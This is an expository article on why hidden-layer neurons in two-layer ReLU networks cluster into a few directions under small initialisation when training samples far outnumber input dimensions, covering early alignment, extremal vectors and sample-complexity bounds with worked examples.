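# Why learned features cluster into a few directions when samples outnumber input dimensions

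## Networks, features and the ratio of samples to dimensions

A neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights until its outputs are close to the labels of its training examples. A hidden layer of neurons sits between the input and the output, and each neuron responds most strongly to one input pattern. When the starting weights are very small and the examples far outnumber the coordinates of each input, many neurons often come to share the same pattern, even though the network's design doesn't require it. A layer of 10,000 neurons can then act like a layer of two.

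In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) trained a network of 10,000 neurons on 5,000 examples. Each input had five coordinates, and each label was a linear function of the input plus random noise. At the end of training, 91% of the neurons pointed close to a single line through the input space, some in each direction. The network came close to the ordinary least-squares fit, a linear function that two neurons can compute exactly.

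Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) first described the effect in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. When a network starts from small weights, its weight vectors gather at a few directions that depend on the training data and not on the size of the network. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, call this condensation and list "weight clustering", "alignment" and "directional convergence" as other names.

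### The network and its training

Throughout, d stands for the input dimension (the number of coordinates in each input), n for the sample count (the number of training examples) and m for the width (the number of hidden neurons). Neuron j has an incoming weight vector wⱼ, with one weight for each input coordinate, and a single output weight aⱼ. Given an input x, it multiplies weights and coordinates pairwise and adds up the products to get wⱼ·x. It outputs that sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. This rule goes by the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The network's output is the weighted total

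f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to m.

"Two-layer" refers to the two sets of weights, the wⱼ and the aⱼ. A neuron is active on x when wⱼ·x is positive. The formula has no constant term, but appending a coordinate fixed at 1 to every input adds a constant term and raises d by 1.

The training examples are pairs of an input xₖ and a label yₖ. The squared loss measures how badly the network fits them:

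L = (1/2n) Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ)².

Gradient descent computes the slope of L with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step downhill, and repeats. Its stochastic version estimates the slope from one example or a small batch at a time. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, the limit in which the steps shrink to zero and the weights follow a smooth path. It is written dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ is the vector of all the weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, note that gradient flow approximates both versions of gradient descent when the steps are small enough. The slope of the ReLU is undefined at zero, so a value has to be chosen there. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, show that only a value of zero guarantees that the flow has a solution for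 all time.

For a single neuron the flow reads

dwⱼ/dt = aⱼ · (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) xₖ,

where the sum runs only over the examples on which neuron j is active. Each remaining error pulls the weight vector towards the input concerned or pushes it away. Inputs on which the neuron is inactive contribute nothing, so a neuron that is inactive on all n examples never moves again.

Whether neurons cluster depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. Small initialisation means starting weights so small that the network's output is close to zero at first. Maennel and colleagues trained 200 neurons to pass through five points on a line, with labels alternating between 1 and 0. With small initialisation, the network usually learned the plain zigzag that joins the points with straight segments. With larger starting weights, it learned a more complicated curve that also fitted the data. Chizat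 and colleagues plotted the weights themselves, in two dimensions, for a network trained on labels from a known network of three neurons. With small initialisation, the neurons aligned with the three directions of the known network. With large starting weights, they barely moved, yet the training loss still fell to nearly zero. Chizat and colleagues call this second regime lazy training. Clustering cannot occur in it, because the neurons roughly keep their random starting directions.

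### Three objects called "learned features"

In their title, Maennel and colleagues use "features" to mean the directions of neurons. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, use the word for the raw input vectors. Elsewhere it means a single input coordinate, or that coordinate's representation in the hidden layer. A small weight matrix W illustrates these differences. It has four rows, one per neuron, and three columns, one per input coordinate.

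| | feature 1 | feature 2 | feature 3 | length of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| neuron 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| neuron 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| neuron 4 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

A neuron direction is a row divided by its length. Each of the m neurons has one, and it is a vector in input space with d coordinates. Neurons 1 and 2 both have the direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), and neurons 3 and 4 both have (2/3, 1/3, −2/3). The layer's four neurons therefore have two distinct directions, which happen to be at right angles.

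A hidden representation is the list of m activations that one sample produces. The sample (1, 1, 0) produces (3, 6, 3, 6), (0, 1, 1) produces (4, 8, 0, 0), and (1, 0, −1) produces (0, 0, 4, 8). Each sample has one hidden representation, and in this example no two point in the same direction.

A feature embedding is a column of W, the vector that maps one input feature into the hidden layer. The three columns are (1, 2, 2, 4), (2, 4, 1, 2) and (2, 4, −2, −4), which also point in three different directions.

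So the neurons of this matrix cluster, but its feature embeddings do not. The clustering does constrain the hidden representations. The second entry is always twice the first and the fourth twice the third, which confines every sample to a plane, though the samples can still spread out within it. Low rank does not imply clustering either. Suppose we replace neuron 2 by (3, 3, 0) and neuron 4 by (−1, 1, 4), the sum and difference of neurons 1 and 3. All four rows still lie in one plane, so the rank remains two, but they now point in four different directions. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that neither a concentration of sample representations nor a low matrix rank establishes that individual neurons are aligned. This will matter for principal components, which capture this kind of low-dimensional structure.

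Feature embeddings and the hidden vectors of training examples can also form different patterns in trained networks. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to reconstruct 10,000 input features through a hidden layer of two units, with a ReLU only at the output layer. With few training examples, the feature embeddings were scattered irregularly, while the hidden vectors of the examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon.

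Most of the proofs concern neuron directions, and nearly all of those are for two-layer networks. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes the extension to deeper ReLU networks as "widely open". A separate literature covers hidden representations, much of it about neural collapse, in which the representations of each class gather at one point late in classifier training. A theorem about the rows of W does not apply to the samples or to the columns without further argument.

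### When neurons count as one

Two neurons with the same direction compute the same thing up to a factor, so one neuron can replace both. Suppose the four neurons in the table have output weights 0.5, 0.25, 1 and −1. Neuron 2 always outputs twice as much as neuron 1, so together they contribute 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 times the output of neuron 1. Neuron 4 likewise outputs twice as much as neuron 3, so together they contribute 1 − 2 = −1 times the output of neuron 3. A network with only neurons 1 and 3, with output weights 1 and −1, therefore computes the same function. The number of distinct neuron directions, here two, is the effective width of the original network.

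ReLU neurons with opposite directions do not merge in this way, because they are active on opposite halves of the input space. But their difference is linear, since max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x) = w·x for every x. This is why a linear function takes two neurons, and why the 10,000 neurons in the opening example lined up in both directions along a single line.

In practice directions never coincide exactly, so defining a cluster requires a tolerance. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Xu, Lin and colleagues use the angular diameter of a group, the largest angle between any two of its members, and speak of condensation when it shrinks towards zero. The 91% in the opening example is the share of neurons whose cosine similarity with the least-squares solution exceeds 0.9 in absolute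 value. This threshold allows a generous angle of almost 26 degrees, but only about 1.5% of random directions in five dimensions would pass, so chance does not explain the result. In two dimensions about 29% would pass, so passing would be much weaker evidence of clustering. A count of directions also ignores length, so a tiny neuron with hardly any effect on the output counts as much as a large one.

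A good fit does not by itself force neurons to cluster. Take inputs with two coordinates p and q, and let the target be p + q. Two neurons along (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute it. So do four neurons along the two axes:

max(0, p) − max(0, −p) + max(0, q) − max(0, −q) = p + q.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study a linear teacher, a known linear function that generates the labels. They prove that networks of width four or more have infinitely many exact fits whose neurons point away from the teacher's line. The gradient is zero at each of these fits, so a network that started at one would stay there. Yet with Gaussian inputs and sufficiently small initial weights, stochastic gradient descent brings every neuron close to one of the teacher's two opposite directions. This alignment comes from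 the path of training, since the loss is also zero at the fits that point elsewhere.

### What changes when n passes d

A linear function v·x fits every training label if v·xₖ = yₖ for all k, which is a system of n equations in d unknowns. When n is at most d, the inputs can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and the system then has a solution for any labels. Random inputs from a continuous distribution are linearly independent with probability one. The inputs can even be mutually orthogonal, the case that Boursier and colleagues analysed in 2022. Orthogonality makes fitting especially easy because adding a multiple of xₖ to v changes the prediction on xₖ without changing the others.

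Once n exceeds d, this freedom is gone. Suppose the first two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 3 and −1. The only linear function that fits them has v = (3, −1), so it predicts 2 for a third input (1, 1). If the third label is 5, no linear function fits all three. More generally, the lists of n labels that linear functions can fit form a subspace of at most d dimensions in n-dimensional space, and noisy labels will almost surely lie outside it.

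A ReLU network can still fit the three examples. One solution uses three neurons in three directions:

f(p, q) = 2.5 max(0, p + q) + 0.5 max(0, p − q) − 3.5 max(0, q − p).

Boursier and Flammarion point out that even with n far above d, a wide enough network without constant terms can interpolate any labels, that is, fit them all exactly, provided no two inputs are proportional. So raising n above d removes the linear solution but not the network's ability to interpolate.

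No neuron can be active on (1, 1) and inactive on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), because its response to (1, 1) is the sum of its responses to the other two. If the inputs are linearly independent, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive examples is possible for some neuron, but some combinations become impossible when n exceeds d. This limits how neurons can move, because a neuron's motion depends on which examples it is active on. During the first phase of training, neurons stop turning at extremal vectors, which are directions fixed by the data that depend on the possible combinations.

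The loss is gradual, though. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts the combinations for inputs in general position. With d = 5, 62 of the 64 combinations remain at n = 6, exactly half remain at n = 10, and about five billion of roughly 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ remain at n = 500. Having one more sample than input dimensions therefore removes very few of the neurons' combinations, even though it is enough to make the linear fit fail.

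The theorems therefore require n well above d. Boursier and Flammarion's full result, that the trained network equals a difference of two ReLU neurons at any width, requires on the order of d³ log d samples. Tsikouras and colleagues' result requires a number of samples proportional to d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the desired accuracy. An accuracy of 0.1 therefore multiplies d by 100.

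The ratio n/d alone does not determine the outcome. When Boursier and Flammarion ran their five-dimensional experiment with 500 samples instead of 5,000, or a hundred per dimension, 69% of the neurons missed the 0.9 threshold. Tsikouras and colleagues also used a hundred samples per dimension in one set of experiments, with d = 20 and n = 2,000, and the neurons aligned in all sixty runs. Their labels had no noise and their networks had at most 64 neurons, whereas Boursier and Flammarion used noisy labels and 10,000 neurons, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

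## How neurons turn toward a few directions early in training

While a network's output is close to zero, the error on each sample, yₖ − f(xₖ), is close to the label yₖ itself. The errors then hardly depend on what the other neurons compute, so each neuron moves almost as if it were alone. The vector that drives it is

D(w) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ xₖ, summed over the samples on which w is active.

This is the average of yₖxₖ over all n samples, with inactive samples counting as zero. Gradient flow for one neuron becomes

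dwⱼ/dt = aⱼ D(wⱼ) and daⱼ/dt = wⱼ·D(wⱼ).

These two equations describe the phase of training called early alignment. *Compressive Sensing* presents replacing the outputs with zero as the key idea of the whole analysis. This approximation is valid only while the outputs stay small.

### Why directions change faster than lengths

The squares aⱼ² and |wⱼ|² both change at the rate 2aⱼ wⱼ·D(wⱼ), so their difference stays constant. If a neuron starts with balanced weights, meaning |aⱼ| = |wⱼ|, they stay balanced throughout training. Its output weight is then s|wⱼ|, where the sign s is fixed at +1 or −1.

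Write r for the length of w and u for its direction, w/r. The push on the neuron is s·r·D. The part of D that points along u changes the length, and the part at right angles to u turns the neuron:

dr/dt = s r (u·D)

du/dt = s (D − (u·D)u)

The second equation has no factor of r because the push is proportional to r, but a push of a given size turns a vector of length r by an amount proportional to 1/r, so the two effects cancel. If the starting weights have scale λ, the direction changes at a rate that depends only on the data, while the length changes at a rate proportional to λ.

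A neuron's length changes in relative terms but stays tiny in absolute terms. A neuron aligned with D grows by a factor of e every 1/|D| units of time, so it takes about log(1/λ)/|D| to reach a length of order one. Dividing λ by 1,000 adds 6.9/|D| to this time but doesn't change the time needed for turning. The output multiplies two small weights, so it is of order λ², and a small enough λ gives the neurons time to finish turning before the output becomes noticeable.

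### The function that neurons climb or descend

Multiplying D(w) by w gives a single number,

G(w) = w·D(w) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ max(0, w·xₖ),

which is the neuron's average response to the samples, weighted by their labels. As long as the set of active samples stays the same, the gradient of G is D. On the unit sphere, the steepest way uphill from u is the part of D at right angles to u, which is exactly the bracket in the equation for du/dt. Neurons with positive output weights therefore climb G on the sphere, and neurons with negative output weights descend it.

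Maennel and colleagues calculated that s·G(u) rises at the rate |D|² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between u and D. So it never falls, and it stops rising only if D is zero or u points along D or directly against it.

*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) illustrates the motion with one sample labelled +1 and two labelled −1. A neuron with positive output weight is active on the positive sample x₁ and one negative sample x₂, so its D is proportional to x₁ − x₂, and it turns towards x₁ and away from x₂. Roughly speaking, a neuron with positive output weight turns towards a direction in which positive samples activate it and negative samples don't, and the reverse holds for a neuron with negative output weight.

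### Sectors and extremal vectors

An activation sector is the set of all weight vectors w for which w·x₁, …, w·xₙ have a particular list of signs. Each sector is a cone with its tip at the origin, or a lower-dimensional piece of the border between cones. Within a sector, D is constant and G is linear.

A neuron with positive output weight turns towards the D of its current sector. If that D lies inside the sector, the neuron settles in that direction. Otherwise, the neuron crosses a border, which changes the set of active samples, and the neuron turns towards a new D. Since G keeps increasing and the number of sectors is finite, the crossings eventually stop.

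Neurons can come to rest at extremal vectors, which are non-zero vectors D that lie in their own sector or directly opposite it. Each sector has at most one extremal vector, and many have none because their D points out of the sector, so the number of sectors is only a loose upper limit on the number of extremal vectors. If no sample is active in a sector, its D is zero, and neurons that start in or enter that sector stay fixed there.

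A neuron's direction can also settle on a border between cones, typically when some labels are negative. Take the samples (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label −1, and a neuron with positive output weight that is active only on the first. Training pushes it along (1, 0) until it becomes active on the second sample too. The push then switches to (0, −1), which makes it inactive on the second sample again. In gradient descent with small steps, the neuron repeatedly crosses the border while moving along it, and its direction ends near (1, −1)/√2. Maennel and colleagues handle such cases by projecting D onto the border. The projection is the same from both sides, so the motion along the border is well defined.

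### Two samples in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has d = 2 and two samples, (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 2. Then

G(w) = 0.5 max(0, w₁) + max(0, w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are here the two coordinates of a single neuron's weight vector. The sectors are the four quadrants and the half-axes between them. A neuron with positive output weight ends up as follows.

| Starting signs of (w₁, w₂) | Active on | D | Final direction |
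|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | both samples | (0.5, 1) | (1, 2)/√5 |
| (+, −) | first sample | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−, +) | second sample | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−, −) | neither | (0, 0) | unchanged |

If the starting directions are uniformly random, a quarter of these neurons fall into each row. The neurons started with a continuous spread of directions and now point in only three, apart from a remaining group that doesn't affect the training outputs.

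The second row gives a numerical example of the separation of speeds. Suppose a balanced neuron starts with length λ in the direction (1, −1)/√2, which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). The second coordinate of its D is zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value while w₁ grows, and the neuron turns toward (1, 0). After 10 units of time, it is within a third of a degree of that direction. Its length has grown about 127-fold, but with λ = 10⁻⁶ it is still only about 0.0001.

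Neurons with negative output weights descend G. Both labels are positive, so these neurons shrink, and gradient descent either turns them until they are inactive on both samples or leaves them close to zero.

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unusual resting places. As a neuron approaches (1, 0) from the quadrant (+, −), G levels off, but on the other side it rises again towards its maximum at (1, 2)/√5. Maennel and colleagues define an extremal vector as a strict local maximum or minimum of G on the sphere, so only (1, 2)/√5 qualifies. Boursier and Flammarion's 2025 definition requires only that D and w have matching or opposite signs on every sample, so all three directions qualify.

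The two definitions differ here because the samples are exactly at right angles. If the second sample is moved to (0.1, 1), a push along either sample also raises the response to the other. Every neuron with positive output weight that starts active on at least one sample then ends up in the direction of (0.6, 1). If the second sample is moved to (−0.1, 1) instead, a push along one sample lowers the response to the other, and there are three local maxima, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.1, 1) and (0.4, 1). A slight change in the angle between the samples therefore decides whether there is one cluster or three. Exact right angles have probability zero when the samples are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

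### The experiments and theorems of 2018

Maennel and colleagues developed this analysis after looking at plots of networks with one input x and a second coordinate fixed at 1. A neuron with weights (p, b) switches on or off at x = −b/p, where the network's graph has a kink. The kink's position determines the neuron's direction up to sign, so if many kinks coincide, many neurons point along the same line.

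To train a network of 200 neurons on five points, they drew the starting weights once and then multiplied all of them by λ. They plotted the learned function for six values of λ between 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.1 and below, the learned function consisted of straight pieces. They saw the same simplicity with two inputs, where a network trained to give the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of a square learned a function that two hidden neurons can compute.

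The order of events also fitted the theory. The kinks moved and lined up with each other while the loss stayed roughly constant, and then the loss fell. In runs with 50 neurons on five points and 100 neurons on ten, the kinks gathered at training points, except those of neurons that stayed tiny. In a further run with many points from a W-shaped line of five straight pieces, the kinks gathered at the line's turning points rather than at individual samples, so the number of clusters followed the shape of the function.

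Maennel and colleagues' main theorem concerns the limit in which λ and the step size both go to zero. They consider small networks built by choosing a set of sectors that have extremal vectors and placing one tiny neuron at each of these vectors. Training such a network to the end gives one function for each choice of sectors. If E sectors have extremal vectors, there are at most 2ᴱ such functions, and they depend only on the data. Maennel and colleagues claim that a network of any width, from almost any starting weights, converges to one of these functions.

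According to a second theorem, adding neurons one at a time produces every function on the list. The procedure starts from an empty hidden layer, adds a tiny neuron at an extremal vector, trains the network until it stops changing, recomputes D from the remaining errors, and repeats. This works because each cluster grows exponentially at the rate |D| of its sector. Clusters therefore become large in order of decreasing |D|, and the time between one cluster becoming large and the next grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

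In the two-sample example, the growth rates are 1.12 for the direction (1, 2)/√5, 1 for (0, 1) and 0.5 for (1, 0). The fastest cluster can fit both labels alone, since max(0, p + 2q) equals 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1). As λ goes to 0, it does so while the other clusters are still negligible, which removes the errors that would have made them grow. But with λ = 10⁻⁶, the neurons at (0, 1) are still about a quarter as long as the leading ones when the leading ones reach length one. Reducing that to 1% would require a λ of about 10⁻¹⁹. When two growth rates are this close, the description of neurons joining one at a time is a poor guide to real training runs.

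The proof is also incomplete. Maennel and colleagues work out in detail how the neurons turn, but they give only what they call a "physicist's proof" for the step from there to the final function.

They tested the one-at-a-time picture on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their algorithm tries each untrained neuron for a few steps, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, trains all the neurons kept so far, and repeats. With many training images, it came close to the test accuracy of ordinary training while using very few neurons relative to the number of images. With fewer images, there was a clear gap in accuracy, which they took as a sign that the idealised model misses part of what gradient descent does.

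### When too few directions remain

Maennel and colleagues also observed that starting with infinitesimal weights can prevent a network from fitting its data. Suppose all labels are positive and all inputs lie inside the unit ball before the constant coordinate is added. The constant coordinate contributes 1 to the product of any two inputs, and the other coordinates together contribute more than −1, so every such product is positive. Moving a neuron's weights toward any sample therefore raises its response to all samples. Every neuron with positive output weight that is active on at least one sample becomes active on all of them, and the only extremal vector is the average of yₖxₖ over the whole dataset.

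The trained network is then equivalent to a single neuron. With one input, a single neuron computes a function that is flat up to some point and then sloped, or the mirror image. The network therefore cannot fit the labels 1, 2 and 1 at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, even if the layer has a million neurons.

Maennel and colleagues concluded that infinitesimal weights are "a bit too strict" as a model of practice. When the weights are small but not infinitesimal, the first phase is shorter and leaves some short neurons in every sector. These neurons can grow later, once the errors have changed. They proposed adding neurons one at a time as a better model of this training, because it can place a new neuron in a sector that the first phase would have emptied.

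However, the network doesn't always recover the missing directions. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) constructed datasets of three samples on which a ReLU network stays equivalent to one neuron, and so never fits the data, for every starting scale below some positive threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on the width, so this can happen in an arbitrarily wide layer whose starting weights are not infinitesimal.

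### From vanishing weights to small ones

A limit theorem doesn't establish how small the starting weights have to be. Min and colleagues objected that the 2018 analysis by Maennel and colleagues gives no explicit bound on the error from treating the output as zero when λ is finite. They also said the argument needs a guarantee that the neurons finish turning before the alignment phase ends, since that phase lasts only for a time of order log(1/λ). Maennel and colleagues do bound the turning time, but only for the idealised flow in which the output is exactly zero.

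Min and colleagues closed both gaps for one kind of classification problem, in which two inputs have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one if they differ. Let μ be the smallest absolute cosine between any two inputs. For a loss summed over the n samples, they prove that the turning takes a time of order log n/√μ. By then each neuron is either active on all the samples of one class and none of the other, or inactive on all samples.

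The result requires extremely small starting weights, below a constant times exp(−(n log n)/√μ)/√m. Ignoring the constant and the width, this bound is 10⁻¹⁰ for ten samples even in the best case, μ = 1. The paper's experiments on MNIST used ordinary Gaussian starting weights with a small variance and still matched the predictions, so the condition probably has more to do with the method of proof than with what training needs.

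Boursier and Flammarion's 2024 theorem covers general data for both regression and classification. The weights start at size λ/√m, and the analysed phase lasts for a time ε log(1/λ)/D_max, where ε is any constant below 1/3 and D_max is the largest length that D can take. No output weight grows by more than a factor of λ^(−2ε) during this phase. By the end, each neuron that the theorem covers is either inactive on all samples or aligned with an extremal vector up to an error of order λ^(ε|D|/D_max).

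Under this guarantee, with λ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.3, output weights may grow up to 4,000-fold and still be below about 0.004 times their unscaled starting values. For the neurons with the largest D, the alignment error is then about 0.016 times a constant that depends on the data. The error is larger for neurons with a smaller D, which turn more slowly.

The theorem assumes that G has no saddle points on the sphere, because a neuron can stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time. It also excludes the small share of neurons that start almost exactly opposite the direction they would have to turn toward, because their turning speed, |D| sin φ, is close to zero at first. The threshold that λ must stay below doesn't depend on the width, which is an advance on earlier results, but Boursier and Flammarion could not determine how it changes with n or d for general data.

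### Why output weights start larger than input weights

In both of their papers, Boursier and Flammarion assume only that each output weight is at least as large in magnitude as the length of the incoming weight vector at the start, |aⱼ| ≥ |wⱼ|. Balanced weights, where the two are equal, are a convenient special case.

The main benefit is that output weights keep their signs. Since aⱼ² − |wⱼ|² never changes, an output weight that starts larger stays larger. It cannot pass through zero, so a neuron that starts out climbing G never switches to descending it. This splits the layer into two groups with fixed membership. The ratio v = wⱼ/aⱼ also stays inside the unit ball, and it obeys

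dv/dt = D − (v·D)v,

an equation without λ. So the argument about the two speeds carries over from the balanced case.

Otherwise, the output weight can change sign, as the two-sample example shows. A neuron that starts with w = λ(1, 1) and a = −0.1λ should descend G because its output weight is negative. But that weight increases at the rate w·D = 1.5λ and becomes positive after about 0.07 units of time, before the neuron has moved appreciably, so the neuron climbs G from then on. If it had started with a = −2λ, the conserved difference would have been 4λ² − 2λ² = 2λ², and its output weight would have stayed at or below about −1.4λ.

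Many common initialization schemes violate the balance condition. If all the weights come from one distribution with mean zero, |wⱼ| is typically about √d times as large as |aⱼ|. Maennel and colleagues assume exact balance but remark that they don't really need it. The difference between |wⱼ|² and |aⱼ|² is of order λ² and becomes negligible once a neuron has grown. Min and colleagues likewise describe balance as a technical convenience.

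That seems right for the turning itself, but the signs of the output weights can change the outcome of training. In Boursier and Flammarion's three-sample problem, some output weights change sign during early alignment if the condition doesn't hold. The layer then keeps neurons in enough directions and later fits all three labels. Dropping the condition doesn't always prevent failure, because in another of their experiments the network failed to fit its data even though its starting weights were unbalanced.

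## Why more samples than dimensions means fewer directions

During early alignment, neurons turn toward extremal vectors, which are directions where the push D on a neuron points along its own weights or directly against them. The number of clusters that can form therefore depends on the number of extremal vectors the training data have. When the number of samples n is at most the input dimension d, the number of extremal vectors can grow exponentially with n. When n is far above d and the labels follow a simple enough function of the inputs, the extremal vectors gather around a few directions.

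### Few samples

Suppose the inputs are mutually orthogonal, which is possible only if n is at most d. A push along one sample then leaves a neuron's response to every other sample unchanged, so the neuron never becomes active on a new one. A neuron with positive output weight keeps responding to the positive samples on which it started active, and it turns away from the negative ones. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, give the resulting direction for neuron j. It is the direction of

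Σₖ |yₖ| xₖ, summed over the samples on which neuron j started active and whose labels have the same sign as aⱼ.

Each non-empty set of samples whose labels share a sign gives one direction, so n₊ positive and n₋ negative samples give 2^(n₊) + 2^(n₋) − 2 directions. Boursier and Flammarion put the number of extremal vectors for orthogonal data at order 2ⁿ, which is correct if all labels share a sign. If the signs are evenly split, the number is closer to 2^(n/2). Ten samples give 1,023 directions in the first case and 62 in the second.

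With this many directions available, neurons rarely share one. For example, 64 orthogonal samples with evenly split signs give more than eight billion directions. For a layer of 30 neurons, a bound by Town and colleagues puts the probability that all 30 turn toward different directions above 98%. A layer would need many billions of neurons to have several in each direction.

Assuming exact right angles overstates the number, though. Suppose the inputs are random with a symmetric distribution, the labels are positive, and d is much larger than n. For any k of the samples, a neuron can rest in the direction of the sum of their yₖxₖ if each of the other n − k samples has a negative product with that sum. Each does so with probability one half. Adding up the probability that all n − k products are negative, over all choices of samples, gives an expected number of about 1.5ⁿ resting directions,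 or 58 for ten samples. The number still grows exponentially, but much more slowly than with exact right angles.

A small n does not guarantee many directions either. In the unit-ball example, where all labels and all inner products between inputs are positive, there is only one extremal vector, whatever n is. Many directions are possible when n is at most d, but whether they exist depends on the angles between the samples.

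### More cones but fewer extremal vectors

Each new sample adds a border between activation sectors. By Cover's formula, the number of cones is at most

2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. This equals 2ⁿ as long as n is at most d. Beyond that, for fixed d, it grows only like a power of n. Maennel and colleagues and Boursier and Flammarion both use the simpler upper bound of order n^d.

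The same bound limits the number of extremal vectors, but it rises with n, so it can't explain why the number of clusters falls. Maennel and colleagues observed that far fewer sectors contain an extremal vector than the bound allows, and that the number depends on the function the network has to fit, as with the W-shaped line.

More samples leave fewer directions because they make the cones thinner. In two dimensions, n samples cut the circle into 2n cones with an average width of 180/n degrees, which is 36 degrees for five samples and 0.36 degrees for 500. A vector inside a cone can be extremal only if the push D lies in the same cone or the one directly opposite. With 500 samples, D must therefore be within a fraction of a degree of the neuron's direction or its opposite.

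The push D also changes less from one cone to the next as n grows, because crossing the border that belongs to sample k changes D by yₖxₖ/n. With many samples, D varies almost smoothly as the neuron turns. Finding the cones that contain their own D then becomes a matter of solving for the directions w where D points exactly along w or against it.

### The push approaches its expected value

To make this precise, let Dₙ(w) stand for the push computed from the n training samples, and D(w) for its expected value over the distribution of the data. D(w) is the mean of yx, with samples on which w is inactive counting as zero. Boursier and Flammarion prove that if the inputs have a continuous distribution, the largest difference between Dₙ(w) and D(w) over all directions w is on average at most of order

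√(d log n / n) × √E|yx|²,

where E|yx|² is the mean squared length of yx.

For one fixed w, this follows from averaging over n samples, with an error of order 1/√n. The theorem is stronger because it covers all directions at once, including those that training selects. The proof uses the fact that Dₙ(w) depends on w only through the set of active samples. For any one set, a large error is exponentially unlikely. There are at most about n^d such sets, and an error bound that holds for all of them at once is larger by a factor of roughly √(log(n^d)) = √(d log n).

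If all 2ⁿ sets of active samples were possible, the logarithm of their number would be n log 2. Dividing by n would leave a constant, so the bound would not shrink as n grew. When the labels are noisy and n is at most d, a neuron can be active on exactly the samples whose noise is positive, so the noise does not cancel. Once n is far above d, no half-space can separate the samples that finely, and most of the noise averages out.

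The table shows the change for d = 5. The third column is the rate √(d log n / n), without the theorem's constants. The last column gives the typical error of Dₙ for a single fixed direction, as a percentage of the length of D. For this column, the inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are noiseless values of a linear function whose coefficient vector has length one, so D has length 0.5.

| Samples n | Possible sets of active samples | √(d log n / n) | Typical error in one direction |
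|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.07 | 114% |
| 500 | about 5 billion | 0.25 | 16% |
| 5,000 | about 52 trillion | 0.09 | 5% |

With ten samples, the error is larger than the push, so the extremal vectors differ from one dataset to another. With 5,000 samples there are far more cones, but the push in each cone is close to a value that hardly depends on which samples were drawn.

This rate depends mainly on the ratio n/d. With a hundred samples per dimension, the rate is 0.25 at d = 5 and 0.28 at d = 20. But the factor √E|yx|² also grows with d. If each coordinate of x has variance one, the length of x is about √d, so for labels of a fixed size the full bound scales like d√(log n / n). To keep the bound small, n must then exceed d² by a logarithmic factor, a much stronger condition than n > d.

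### From pushes to directions

Boursier and Flammarion also prove that, with enough samples, the extremal vectors of the training data lie close to the population ones, which doesn't follow immediately from a small error in the push. A population extremal vector is a vector D(w) that is zero or points along w or directly against it. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample count of order d log d above which every extremal vector of the training data lies within ε of a population one, with probability at least 1 − O(1/n). The inputs must again have a continuous distribution, and |yx| must have a finite fourth moment.

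The proof first removes from the sphere all directions w for which D(w) is within ε/2 of a population extremal vector. For every remaining w, the direction of D(w) differs from both w and −w by at least some positive amount Δ, and the length of D(w) is also at least Δ. If Dₙ differs from D by less than about Δ²/2, Dₙ(w) can't align with w or −w, so the training data have no extremal vector for any of these w.

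The required sample count grows in proportion to 1/Δ⁴ or 1/ε², whichever is larger, up to a logarithm. A Δ of 0.1 therefore multiplies the count by 10,000. Both Δ and the constant in front of d log d depend on the distribution of the data. Data with more dimensions has a different distribution, which can have a larger constant, so the required count can grow faster than d log d. A rate of order d log d therefore doesn't guarantee that a few samples per dimension are enough.

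The proposition also limits where the extremal vectors lie but not how many there are, so several thin cones near the same population direction may each contain an extremal vector. This hardly matters for clustering, because neurons that converge to these vectors still form one group at any reasonable tolerance.

A more serious gap is that the proposition does not constrain the direction of short vectors. If the labels are pure noise, D(w) is zero for every w, and the proposition guarantees only that every extremal vector of the training data is short. So a large n reduces the number of directions only if the labels contain a signal that does not average to zero. The number of directions that remain depends on the structure of that signal.

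### A linear teacher leaves one line

For a linear teacher, the answer is exact. Let the labels be y = β·x plus noise, where β is a fixed vector and the noise has mean zero and is independent of x. Assume the inputs are symmetric, meaning x and −x are equally likely. Let Σ, without an index, be the covariance matrix of the inputs, E[xxᵀ].

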